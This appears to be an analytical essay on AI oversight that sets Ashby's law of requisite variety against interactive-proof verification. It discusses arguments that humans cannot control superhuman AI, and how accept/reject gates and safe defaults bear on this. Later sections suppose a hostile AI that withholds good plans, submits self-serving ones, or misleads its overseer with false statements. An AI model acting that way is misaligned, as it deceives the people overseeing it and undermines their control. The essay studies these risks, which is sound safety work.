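# Can a weak verifier oversee a stronger AI? Ashby's law of requisite variety and the reply from interactive proofs

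## Ashby's law and the basic terms of proof checking

A central problem in AI safety is how people can supervise systems more capable than they are. Suppose an AI system has drawn up a plan for rerouting power around a national grid, and nobody on the operator's staff could have written it. An engineer has to decide whether to run the plan. She cannot retrace the work that went into it, but she wants to know before running it whether it contains any flaws, accidental or deliberate.

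Two bodies of theory bear on her position, and they seem to point in opposite directions. One comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its best-known theorem, Ashby's law of requisite variety, limits what a controller with few moves can do against an environment with many, and some writers infer from it that humans cannot oversee an AI more capable than themselves. The other comes from theoretical computer science, where researchers since the 1980s have studied how a party with little computing power can check the claims of a party with a great deal. The two theories concern different quantities, and much of the dispute stems from that difference.

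### Ashby's table

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, wanted to know what principles govern any attempt to restore a sick organism to normal function. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), he sets out his law as a game between two players, D and R, who can both see a table of outcomes. D first picks a row, then R, knowing the row, picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome.

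D stands for disturbance, a move by the environment that threatens to push something important out of range, such as a gust of wind hitting an aeroplane. R is the regulator, whose job is to keep that important thing in range. In his theory of regulation, Ashby assumes that someone outside the game has already decided which outcomes are acceptable, for example that a cat must stay dry and a fish must stay wet.

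In the engineer's case, the rows are the plans the AI might submit, the columns are her possible responses, and the cells are the resulting effects on the grid. A plan with ten thousand switching steps is still one row, because Ashby allows a disturbance to have any number of components. The complexity of a real case is therefore not enough on its own to make the table inapplicable.

Variety is Ashby's word for the number of distinct elements in a set, or for the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. A string of twelve letters that contains only a's, b's and c's has a variety of three. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits, and a set of 1,024 possible disturbances has a variety of 10 bits. Variety depends partly on the observer. Ashby's example is a semaphore with two arms that can each take eight positions. This gives 64 signals, but a distant observer who cannot tell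 one arm from the other can distinguish only 36.

In Ashby's account, a regulator works by blocking variety. The weather outside an air-conditioned room may vary widely while the temperature inside stays the same. If you can tell from the room's temperature that the day is heating up, the air conditioner is failing. A perfect regulator allows only one outcome, so the variety of outcomes is zero bits.

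### The counting bound

How well R can do depends on the table, and very little holds for all tables. Ashby therefore imposes a condition: no outcome appears twice in the same column. If R then makes the same reply every time, each change of disturbance shows up as a change of outcome, so R has to respond differently to different disturbances if it is to achieve anything. Ashby's example has nine disturbances and three responses. Here is a smaller table that also meets the condition:

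| Disturbance | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | q | r |
| 2 | q | p | s |
| 3 | r | s | p |
| 4 | t | t | t |
| 5 | s | u | q |
| 6 | u | r | v |

Under this condition the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. The table has |D| rows, one for each disturbance, and |R| columns, one for each response. A strategy for R assigns one column to each row, so some column is assigned to at least |D|/|R| rows. No outcome repeats within that column, so those rows produce at least |D|/|R| different outcomes. Ashby's own version goes down the table row by row. R can keep the outcome the same only by choosing a new column for each row, and after |R| rows it has used them all.

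If R has two responses to 1,024 disturbances, one of the two columns must serve at least 512 rows, so there are at least 512 different outcomes. A third response lowers the minimum to 342. R would need 1,024 responses, one for each disturbance, to hold the outcome to a single value.

This is a lower bound, and R may be unable to reach it. For the table above, the bound is 6/3, or two outcomes. But disturbance 4 leads to t whatever R does, and t occurs in no other row. The other five rows need at least two more outcomes, because each outcome appears at most once in each of the three columns and so can cover at most three rows. The fewest outcomes R can achieve is therefore three (p, t and u). A low count also doesn't mean a good result, since a regulator that always produces the same disastrous outcome does very well by this measure.

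If the law's condition is met, no new device or cleverer machine will get round it, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a rectangular table. Ashby says it therefore "owes nothing to experiment". Anyone who disputes the law's application to a real system has to check whether that system's table meets the condition.

### Repeated outcomes and the K term

In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction. With V(D), V(R) and V(E) for the varieties in bits of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, the bound reads

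V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

For the example of 1,024 disturbances and two responses this is 10 − 1 = 9 bits, which is 512 outcomes again.

Many real tables do have repeats in their columns. Ashby gives one himself, a little earlier in the same chapter, with five disturbances and four responses. Two of its four columns are enough to make the point:

| Disturbance | β | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | a |
| 2 | d | a |
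| 3 | a | a |
| 4 | b | a |
| 5 | a | b |

Suppose that R wants a. It can get a every time by using γ against disturbances 1 to 4 and β against disturbance 5. If disturbance 5 never occurs, R can always use γ and need not observe the disturbance. With five disturbances and two responses, the simple bound would give at least three outcomes. It doesn't apply here because four of the five cells in column γ hold the same letter, which breaks the bound's condition.

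The repair is easy. Let each outcome appear up to k times in a column. A column that serves |D|/|R| rows then gives at least |D|/(k|R|) outcomes, and in bits

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − log₂ k.

Ashby derives this extension in section 11/9 of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. (One electronic transcription prints "log V" for the last term, which takes the logarithm of a quantity that is already a logarithm. The 1956 printing has the correct term.) Later writers tend to quote the form V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* does, where K is a constant reduction in variety due to "buffering". The two forms agree if K is log₂ k, and Ashby himself uses the letter K when he restates the result in terms of entropy.

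Buffering is a physical description of what repeated letters in a table represent. Heylighen (2014), in *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation*, calls it passive regulation, the kind that shock absorbers and fur provide. The system absorbs disturbances through its bulk, without needing to detect which one has occurred. Ashby's example is the tortoise's shell, which keeps the tortoise unhurt through many different bites and blows. In the table, this appears as one outcome filling many cells of one column.

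The minimum number of outcomes depends heavily on K. In the earlier example with 1,024 disturbances and two responses, the minimum drops from 512 outcomes to eight if each outcome can appear up to 64 times in a column (10 − 1 − 6 = 3 bits). If each can appear up to 512 times, the minimum drops to one, and the bound no longer rules out complete regulation by a regulator with only two responses.

For this reason Principia Cybernetica Web rejects the simplified version of the law, that a controller must have at least as much variety as whatever it controls. Its counterexample is a bacterium that usually manages to find food and avoid poison with just two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements. The five-row table above makes the point more precisely, since nobody has written out the bacterium's table or counted its outcomes.

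A stricter definition of a disturbance can rescue the slogan. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) restates the law by counting two states of the environment as one if they do not call for different behaviour. A system then needs at least as many behaviours as its environment has states. This is true, but the slack that was in K is now in the count of disturbances, which may be far smaller than it first appeared. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) remarks in a footnote that the way of counting disturbances "does a lot of the work" in the law, and treats it as the key assumption behind any real application. That seems right, because we can't conclude anything from a large number of possible disturbances until we know how many of them need different responses.

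### Choosing the response

R has more advantages in the game than it seems. R sees the whole table and the row D has picked, and may use any rule to choose a column based on that row. With 1,024 disturbances and two responses, there are 2^1,024 such rules, and R can use the best one without doing any work to find or apply it.

The entropy version of the law makes this easier to see. Let H(D) be the average uncertainty, in bits, about which disturbance will occur, and H(R|D) the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. The condition on columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R): with the response held fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Ashby's derivation is then

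H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E),

where the first two expressions are equal because each is the joint uncertainty of D and R. Rearranged, this gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D).

The last term is zero when the disturbance determines the response, and any positive value raises the lower bound. Heylighen interprets this term as a lack of knowledge. Having many antidotes, for example, is of little use to someone who does not know which snake bit him. Heylighen's inequality is the same, except that it also subtracts buffering at the end.

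Neither inequality has a term for the time or effort needed to choose the right response. The closest either comes is a term for lack of knowledge. If a fixed rule determines the right response to each disturbance, then a regulator that applies the rule has H(R|D) = 0, whether applying it takes a second or longer than the age of the universe. (This is an inference from the algebra; neither Ashby nor Heylighen puts it in these terms.) How many responses a regulator needs and how hard it is to choose the right one are separate questions, and Ashby's law bounds only the number of responses. Even if the engineer's two buttons, "run" and "do not run", are enough, she still needs to know which one to press.

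### Prover and verifier

The cost of reaching the right verdict is what computer scientists measure, and for this they have a small vocabulary of their own. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. This is the usual stand-in for "feasible", and a generous one. Three classes of yes-or-no question come up again and again:

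- P contains the questions that a machine can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a machine can check in polynomial time, such as a completed timetable for the question whether a clash-free timetable exists.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a machine can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. Most researchers believe the three classes are different, though nobody has proved it.

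In an interactive proof, a prover claims an answer and argues for it, and a verifier asks questions, may toss coins, and then accepts or rejects. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) traces the definition to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, with a similar one by Babai. The verifier must run in polynomial time, while the prover has unlimited time and memory, so the gap in ability between them is part of the definition.

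Two numbers describe how well such a system works. In the notation of *Short Quantum Games*, let L be the set of true claims and x the claim under discussion:

- Completeness: if x is in L, some prover can get the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − c.
- Soundness: if x is not in L, no prover can get the verifier to accept with probability greater than s.

The number c is the completeness error, and s is the soundness error. An ordinary written proof is the special case with a single message and both errors equal to zero, which *State of the Art Report* (2023) calls perfect completeness and perfect soundness. For scale, *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026), which sets proof tasks for AI agents, has six families of tasks with a soundness error below 2^−23, or about one in eight million.

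Completeness requires only that some prover succeeds, so it describes what happens when the capable party cooperates. Soundness covers every possible prover, including one that knows the verifier's full procedure and wants to deceive it. If the engineer had a checking procedure of this kind, completeness would mean that a good plan from an honest AI usually gets run. Soundness would limit the chance of running a bad plan, whatever the AI is like or wants, so she would not have to trust it. *State of the Art Report* describes a weaker notion, the argument system, as sound only against provers that themselves run in polynomial time.

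Like Ashby's acceptable outcomes, the set L comes from outside. Someone must define what makes a plan good before there is a claim to check.

The guarantees also hold only for a particular verifier following a particular procedure. *Trust but Verify* (2026) studies the case where the verifier is a language model with no further training for the job. Near the limit of its competence, such a model may reject sound arguments, which damages completeness, or miss flaws in bad ones, which damages soundness. The paper therefore claims neither property and instead tests whether the back-and-forth separates reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice.

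The last term, oracle, means a source of answers that a machine can query but cannot look inside. Each query counts as a single step, however hard the question would otherwise be. A database can be an oracle, and so can human judgement. For example, the engineer may be able to tell at once whether a two-hour blackout in one district is acceptable if it keeps a hospital running. She could not write down how she decides, so the AI and a verifier can only ask her for the answer and cannot go through her reasoning line by line.

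## The objection that a less capable overseer has too few responses

### Published versions

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, defends the most general form of the conclusion. He argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can at best hope to make it safer, but not completely safe. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also handle the easier cases. He also holds that where the survival of humanity is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". By this standard, a regulator that blocks most of the variety but lets a little through fails, even though it may do well by ordinary engineering standards.

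In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre explains Ashby's law by saying that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has degrees of freedom. He thinks superhuman general-purpose AI would be "inherently uncontrollable", and asks how anyone could control something they can neither understand nor predict.

In a later paper, *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that to control an AI system, people would need to understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He expects them to fail, partly because the AI would be a faster and more strategic opponent, and partly because developers in a race neglect controls. But he thinks they would fail even with a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what people want, because its thinking would be so much faster and more complex than theirs.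 He compares their position to that of a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the rate of her company. He thinks control might still be possible in theory if developers formally verified their systems, built them with extreme care and expanded them gradually.

Several papers from 2026 apply the law to AI agents, which plan and act through software tools with little supervision. The boldest claim is in *The CASE Framework*, where Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". They reason that the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while "human cognitive variety is fixed". They describe earlier applications of Ashby's law to AI governance as qualitative, and propose turning it into a test that a company can pass or fail.

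One of their two inequalities cannot serve as a test. It reads

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the two, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. This can never exceed the entropy of either, so every overseer satisfies the inequality, good or bad. A supervisor who approves everything has H(O) = 0. Her verdicts reveal nothing about what the agents did, so H(A|O) = H(A), and she passes with 0 ≥ 0.

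Their other inequality, V_human × G ≥ V_agents, can fail. G is the gain from aids such as automated triage, summaries and AI-assisted supervision, so even this version of the objection applies only to people working without them. The inequality also has no counterpart to Ashby's K, so it does not account for different behaviours that lead to the same outcome.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats requisite variety as one of four conditions for being in control. The others are the ability to set goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and subsystems whose goals agree with those of the whole. In one example, a person oversees an assembly process that is too complex for her, cannot decide what to do, and so does nothing.

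Janssen (2026) is more cautious in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. He argues that a single audit cannot be the only oversight of agents that choose their paths as they run, because the audit happens once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. But he calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", and his register of claims grades it C, meaning a defensible inference that others may contest.

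### The argument as numbered premises

Here is a reconstruction that uses the law with its condition intact:

1. The AI is the disturbance, and the human overseer is the regulator.
2. A more capable AI has more distinct behaviours open to it.
3. The overseer has far fewer responses than the AI has behaviours.
4. If the overseer responds in the same way to two different behaviours, the outcomes differ, and the difference matters.
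5. So there are more outcomes than she can accept.
6. So some unacceptable outcomes get through.

Ashby's theorem gives only the minimum number of outcomes, assuming premises 3 and 4. Premise 4 is his condition on the columns of the table, and anyone who uses the argument has to show that it holds for the AI in question. Some writers omit this condition. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), for example, states as a theorem that a regulator R can completely control an environment E only if V(R) ≥ V(E). Ashby's own table with five disturbances and two useful responses is a counterexample.

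Step 5 also depends on the number of acceptable outcomes, A, which the theorem doesn't provide. Since no outcome appears twice in a column, each column has at most A acceptable cells, so |R| responses can deal with at most |R| × A disturbances. The rest lead to an unacceptable outcome whatever the overseer does. With 1,024 behaviours, two responses and 100 acceptable outcomes, at least 824 behaviours lead to an unacceptable outcome. If 600 outcomes are acceptable, the count no longer guarantees any failures.

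So when its premises hold, the objection is very strong, and a cleverer overseer with the same responses would do no better. Whether premise 4 holds depends largely on what we count as an outcome. If the engineer wants to dictate how the AI reroutes power, switch by switch, every plan is a different outcome and premise 4 is true almost by definition. If she only cares whether homes and hospitals keep their supply, thousands of plans may lead to the same outcome. Most of Aguirre's requirements concern control over the AI itself. Chin and colleagues instead define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and they think people could keep this ability without directly controlling the AI. The law threatens Aguirre's kind of control much more than theirs.

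### Does capability bring variety?

Variety counts possible responses and doesn't measure capability, so Premise 2 is less obvious than it sounds. A random-number generator that prints 100 bits has 2^100 possible outputs and no capability. A chess program that always plays the same excellent move in a given position has no variety in that position, but it may still beat every opponent.

A defender of the premise could count effects instead of outputs. An AI that can write working software or persuade strangers can bring about many states of the world that a random-number generator can't. This seems right as a rough tendency, but it is an empirical claim about AI systems, and Ashby's theorem doesn't support it.

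Telukunta and colleagues attribute the growth in variety to the number of agents and tools, which does not measure how clever the agents are. Ten agents with eight possible moves each have 8^10 joint behaviours, just over a billion, or 30 bits. A caretaker can easily manage thirty light switches, which have the same number of possible settings.

She copes because she can flip any combination of the thirty switches, so her responses multiply as well. This is a problem for premise 3. A typed instruction of 100 characters, drawn from 32 symbols, can take 2^500 forms. People have plenty of instructions to choose from, but they tend to lack the time and knowledge to pick the right one.

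*The CASE Framework* describes a hypothetical scenario that illustrates this, although the paper uses it to show how failures spread. An agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records this conclusion in a shared store. Other agents read the record, lock accounts and quarantine devices, and the staff receive thousands of plausible tickets. Correcting the record early would have prevented most of the damage. The staff may well have had that response available, but they couldn't see that the tickets had a common cause.

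### What a system can do and what it will do

Chin and colleagues distinguish between a controller's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, and its effective variety, which is what it will do. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard but have settings that never let it run at full power. They interpret Ashby's law as being about effective variety.

They draw the distinction for the controller, but it seems just as important for the AI. An AI that could sabotage the grid but never would adds no actual disturbances. If the engineer knew this, she could ignore the sabotage plans. Otherwise, she has to count everything the AI can do, including behaviour it has never shown.

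Aguirre can therefore use the larger count when he argues about an AI that works against its overseers, but not when he argues about a perfectly aligned AI, which would not knowingly choose a plan that leads to an unacceptable outcome. People might still lose the power to direct events, which could be a serious loss. But that is a different complaint from premise 6, and the law gives no reason to expect bad outcomes from such an AI.

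The distinction makes premise 3 more plausible when applied to the overseer. Suppose the engineer has two buttons but always presses "run" because she cannot tell good plans from bad ones. She uses only one of her two available responses, so her effective variety is zero bits. On this reading, premise 3 means that the overseer has too few responses she knows how to use. Ashby's count of available responses leaves out this difficulty of choosing among them.

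### Touchette and Lloyd's limit on control

The most careful mathematical result in this area comes from physics and has nothing to do with AI. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare controllers that act blindly (open-loop control) with controllers that first observe the system (closed-loop control). Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the state of the controller, which determines its action. The entropy removed is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). Their bound is

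ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_open is the most entropy a blind controller can remove, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system and the controller. Each bit the controller learns lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

Touchette and Lloyd prove this by treating the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed whole with constant entropy. A shorter proof works if ΔH_open is the maximum over all starting distributions. After the observation, the average uncertainty about the system is H(X) − I(X;C). The controller's state fixes its action, so it can remove no more of this uncertainty than a blind controller could, at most ΔH_open. At least H(X) − I(X;C) − ΔH_open bits of uncertainty therefore remain for someone who knows what the controller observed, and anyone else is at least as uncertain.

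Their simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. Suppose both states are equally likely, so H(X) is one bit. Flipping without seeing the state removes no uncertainty, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that sees the state can flip every 1 and leave every 0, which removes the whole bit. If its reading is wrong a tenth of the time, I(X;C) drops to about 0.53 bits and at least 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, a minimum the controller reaches by flipping whenever the reading is 1.

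If the controller could reset the state to 0, it would not need to observe anything. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative because they send several states to one. They appear to play the same role as repeated outcomes in a column of Ashby's table, although this comparison is an inference. Another link to Ashby is that mutual information cannot exceed H(C), so a controller with only two states gains at most one bit from observation, however much there is to observe.

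The bound also has consequences for speed. Touchette and Lloyd apply it to a chaotic system in which every available action magnifies small differences. If even the gentlest action doubles them at each step, the controller must gather at least one bit per step just to stop its uncertainty from growing. A controller that looked only once every fifty steps, like Aguirre's slow chief executive, would need fifty bits per look. That means measuring the state to about one part in 10^15. (The application to the chief executive is an inference, and it would exaggerate her difficulty if the company's staff corrected their own mistakes.)

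The bound measures the reduction of uncertainty about the system's state. Touchette and Lloyd call this a prerequisite to control and acknowledge that control requires more. As with Ashby's count, the entropy that remains does not determine whether the result is good. It can be low when the result is bad, and a grid with 1,024 equally likely and equally satisfactory states has ten bits of entropy. Like Ashby's inequalities, the bound has no term for the computation needed to find out whether a plan is safe.

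### Which premise each reply denies

The reply that an overseer needs only two responses, accept and reject, contradicts premise 4. If rejecting a plan always leaves the grid as it was, then that one response produces the same outcome for a great many behaviours.

The reply that checking can take little effort denies premise 3, if the premise means that the overseer knows how to use too few responses. She may be able to choose the right response by checking a plan that she could never have written. Proof systems with a single untrusted prover extend this reply to some work that depends on human judgement. Arguments from undecidability raise a different challenge to this reply, because they concern questions that no general procedure can settle, however many responses the overseer has.

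Debate between two AIs is a reason to reject premise 1, or at least the assumption that all of the AI's ability works against the overseer. One AI looks for flaws in the other's claims, so some of that ability is used for regulation.

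## The reply that accept and reject are enough responses

### A column with one outcome

The engineer has two buttons, and the AI may submit any of 1,024 plans. Under Ashby's condition, two responses would leave at least 512 outcomes. But suppose that when she presses "do not run", the grid stays as it was, whichever plan she has turned down. Her table then looks like this, where e1, e2 and so on are the effects of running each plan, and n is the default outcome, which is what happens when she rejects a proposal:

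| Plan | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e1 | n |
| 2 | e2 | n |
| 3 | e3 | n |
| … | … | … |
| 1,024 | e1024 | n |

This arrangement is a gate, so nothing the AI proposes takes effect unless the overseer accepts it. Ashby's simple bound requires that no column repeat an outcome. The "accept" column may meet this condition, with 1,024 different outcomes, but the "reject" column repeats one outcome 1,024 times, so the bound doesn't apply. Ashby's extension for repeated outcomes does apply, but with k = 1,024 it gives a minimum of 10 − 1 − 10 = −1 bits, or half an outcome, which rules out nothing.

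Suppose that 16 of the plans are acceptable, and that leaving the grid alone is acceptable too. If the engineer accepts those 16 and rejects the other 1,008, there are 17 possible outcomes, all of them acceptable. If the "reject" column had held 1,024 different outcomes, she could have reached an acceptable outcome for at most 34 plans, because each of the two columns would have had at most 17 acceptable cells.

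Her verdict carries very little information. If every plan is equally likely, she accepts one in 64, and the entropy of the verdict is

(1/64) log₂ 64 + (63/64) log₂ (64/63) ≈ 0.12 bits.

Yet the uncertainty about the outcome is only about 0.18 bits, compared with ten bits if she accepted everything. This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's limit, because a controller who never looked at the plans could remove all ten bits by rejecting every one. So the engineer reads the plans to allow 16 good outcomes, not to reduce the variety of outcomes.

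A gate that always rejects is safe but useless. By Ashby's measure it is a perfect regulator, because it allows only one outcome. In proof-system terms, its soundness error is zero but it has no completeness, because it rejects even an honest prover with a good plan. Anyone who recommends a gate therefore has to show that it accepts good plans as well as stopping bad ones.

### Ashby's vetoer

Ashby's theory already included a judgement with only two values. In section 12/14 of his *Introduction*, "Regulation by vetoer", Ashby describes a regulator whose input is either "good" or "bad". The regulator R and the system T it regulates are machines that move from state to state, partly at random. When T is in an acceptable state, R's input is "good", and R can rest in whatever state it is in. Otherwise the input is "bad", and R cannot rest. The pair can therefore come to rest only when T is in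 an acceptable state. Until then R keeps moving, and its movements keep changing T's state.

Although the input has only two values, R itself needs many states. With too few, the pair could cycle forever through states that include unacceptable ones. Ashby's remedy is to give R plenty of states and, while its input is "bad", some chance of getting from any state to any other. This makes the risk of getting stuck as small as the designer likes. R needs the extra states to produce new things to try. The judgement itself still takes only two values, so R's need for variety is not a concession to the objection.

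Ashby's homeostat, a machine he built to demonstrate the principle, uses separate parts to try settings and to check the result. Four boxes of components act on one another, and the machine has reached its goal when four needles are stable at their central positions. A table of random numbers supplies new settings for the boxes, and a relay with two states checks the needles. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) puts the number of combinations at about 300,000. The relay, which he compares to a tap, lets new settings through as long as the needles are out of place and shuts off the supply once they are stable.

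The bacterium in Principia Cybernetica Web's counterexample seems to work much the same way. Its random movements take it to new places, and its two actions, speeding up and slowing down, affect how long it stays in each.

But the bacterium has to enter a poisonous place before it can react to the poison, and the homeostat goes through bad states on the way to a good one. This does no harm when the only consequence is a swinging needle. The engineer can't try 1,008 bad plans on a live grid, so she has to reject them before they take effect. A device like the vetoer would be enough for her only if it worked on proposals instead of on the grid.

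Ashby discusses a way of doing this, although he offers it as a way to save time. His "method of models" is to search in something that corresponds to the real system and then carry the answer back. The astronomers Leverrier and Adams found Neptune this way in a few months with pencil and paper, when a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. A written plan is a model in this sense, and the engineer can reject it without touching the grid. Her verdict is only as good as how closely the plan corresponds to what would happen if she ran it.

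### Responses, discrimination and search

A gate needs three things that are easy to confuse when they are all called variety. The overseer needs responses, and "accept" and "reject", which carry at most one bit, are enough here. She also needs discrimination, meaning that her verdicts must distinguish good plans from bad ones. Finally, someone has to search for good plans to submit.

The engineer can lose all ability to tell good plans from bad without any change in the number of her responses or the entropy of her verdicts. Suppose she accepts 16 plans picked at random. Her verdict still has an entropy of 0.12 bits, and there are still 17 outcomes, but on average only one in 64 of the plans she accepts is good.

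She may also need to know far more than a single verdict conveys. There are about 2^116 ways to choose 16 plans out of 1,024, so if the good plans follow no pattern, it takes about 116 bits to specify which ones they are, even though each verdict is a single yes or no. In *Law of Requisite Variety*, Umpleby interprets Ashby's law to mean that the information available limits how much appropriate selection anyone can perform. Heylighen and Joslyn (1993), in *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, point out that more variety makes the selection harder and the necessary knowledge more complex. The gate helps by leaving the engineer only two actions to choose between, but it doesn't reduce the number of plans she has to tell apart.

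When good plans are rare, even a low error rate can mean that many of the accepted plans are bad. Suppose the engineer accepts every good plan but also accepts one in a hundred bad ones. If the plans arrive at random, she accepts about ten bad plans for every 16 good ones, so nearly two in five of the plans she runs are bad. If half of the submitted plans are good, only about one in a hundred of the plans she runs is bad. A better search therefore makes the plans she runs safer, as long as the searcher isn't looking for bad plans that she would accept.

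### Leaving the search to the AI

With 16 good plans among 1,024, a random source would have to submit 64 plans on average to find a good one, which is tedious but possible. On a harder problem where only one plan in 2^60 is good, a machine testing a million random plans a second would need more than 36,000 years on average. The gate is useful on such problems only if something much better than chance proposes the plans, and in the engineer's case this is the AI.

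The idea that people could get more selection out of a machine than they put into it goes back to Ashby. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, he asks how people of ordinary intelligence could build a machine to solve problems beyond their own intellect. He thinks producing ideas is easy. A child who doodles mathematical symbols for long enough will write a true equation, but will write false ones just as readily. With some mathematical training, the child becomes "not more but less productive", because he has learned to select. Ashby therefore proposes to let a random source generate the possibilities and a machine pick out the answer.

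People can still direct such a machine, because selection can take place in two stages. In Ashby's example, a man who needs a plumber chooses Green over Brown, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Krippendorff, in *Intelligence Amplification*, describes the general arrangement as a loop in which one system generates alternatives and another selects among them by an external criterion. The loop stops when an alternative meets the criterion. The designer doesn't need to know the full range of alternatives.

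With the engineer's gate, the human does the judging, whereas in Ashby's design the machine does. If Ashby is right that discrimination is the remarkable part of genius, the gate seems to leave the engineer with the hard part.

Measured in bits, however, the human reviewer does very little. When one plan in 64 is good, finding a good one takes six bits of selection. If half the plans the AI submits are good, the AI has done five of those bits, and her correct verdict supplies the sixth. If only one plan in 2^60 is good, and half of those submitted still are, the AI does 59 bits and she does one. This is an inference from Ashby's way of measuring selection; he doesn't discuss a human who accepts or rejects plans. Her one bit could still be the hardest to get right, because bits measure how far she narrows the field, not how hard it is to do so.

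In principle, she could direct even a very large search herself with a few hundred yes-or-no answers. Ashby imagines looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10^73 in the visible universe. If someone can repeatedly say which half of the remaining atoms contains it, the search takes about 243 answers, or just over four minutes at one answer a second. But each answer is about a whole group of possibilities, and an engineer who can judge a finished plan may not know whether any good plan starts by opening a particular switch.

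If the engineer leaves the search to the AI, she gives up some control over the result. In the first table of Ashby's chapter on requisite variety, the regulator can force any of three outcomes whatever the disturbance, which Ashby calls complete control. The engineer can force only n. If the AI never submits the plan she would like best, she won't get it. Her veto can keep the grid within acceptable limits, but it gives her much less than what Aguirre means by control, which is the power to redirect the AI.

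### When rejection is not harmless

The objector can grant all of this and still deny that n exists. The gate defeats the counting bound because every rejection leads to the same outcome, and it is safe because that outcome is acceptable. In many real systems, one or both of these conditions may be false.

Sometimes the overseer has to decide while the process is already running. Ashby's table covers cases where the regulator finishes acting before the outcome starts to take shape, as when a mouse gets to its hole before the cat's claws strike. Where the regulator can't act in time, Ashby says that this kind of regulation is impossible and that the best one can hope for is an imperfect kind. For instance, the thermostat of a water bath can't detect a cold flask until the water has begun to cool.

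Suppose, then, that the AI operates the grid directly and has begun one of 1,024 switching sequences by the time the engineer can respond. She can let it continue or stop it where it is:

| Sequence | Continue | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e1 | h1 |
| 2 | e2 | h2 |
| 3 | e3 | h3 |
| … | … | … |
| 1,024 | e1024 | h1024 |

Each h is a half-switched grid whose state depends on what the AI had already done. If these states are all different, no outcome appears twice in either column, and the counting bound applies in full again. Any rule the engineer follows then leads to at least 512 different outcomes. If 17 outcomes are acceptable, at most 34 sequences can end well, and the other 990 end badly even if she understands all of them perfectly.

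Delay produces a milder version of the same problem. Suppose one of 32 faults has struck the grid and the AI can submit any of 32 plans, so the table again has 1,024 rows. There is time for only one submission, so rejecting the plan leaves the fault uncorrected. The "reject" column now has 32 different outcomes, each appearing 32 times. If no outcome appears more often than that in the "accept" column, the minimum is 10 − 1 − 5 = 4 bits, or 16 outcomes.

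How bad this is depends on the faults. Suppose the grid can withstand eight of them, but each of the other 24 causes unacceptable damage unless someone corrects it, and only one of the 32 plans corrects it. In 24 × 31 = 744 of the 1,024 rows, the outcome is then unacceptable whether the verifier accepts or rejects the plan.

Moreover, the AI chooses which plan to submit. If the default is safe, an AI that withholds good plans can at worst waste the engineer's time, but if the default is a burning transformer, it can cause harm by submitting a useless plan. It could also submit a plan that serves its own purposes and is only slightly better than the fire, and she would have good reason to accept. A safe default therefore provides much of her protection against a hostile AI, regardless of how well she judges plans.

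Reading a proposal can also affect the outcome, even if the proposal is rejected. Suppose a plan falsely states that a certain power line is dead. The engineer rejects the plan for another reason, but she remembers the statement and sends a repair crew to the line. Rejecting the plan leaves the grid unchanged, but the outcome still depends on which plan she read.

In Ashby's example, a fencer has to watch his opponent closely, so he takes in a great deal of information, but if he parries well, none of it affects his blood volume. In the same way, the engineer can safely learn things from a bad plan if they have no effect on anything important. She could ask the AI for a list of switch settings without commentary, which would leave less room for misleading her but might also remove the explanation she needs to reach a verdict.

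The default can also get worse over time. Ashby points out that when a regulator faces a series of disturbances, we need a new definition of success for the whole series. Someone who buys three lottery tickets and wins on one has done well, but someone who is tried for murder three times and acquitted once has not. A series of verdicts raises the same issue. Suppose the engineer accepts twelve plans, each of which takes one spare line out of service and is harmless on its own. Rejecting the thirteenth leaves the grid as it was, but the plans she has already accepted may have left it with no spare capacity for the next storm.

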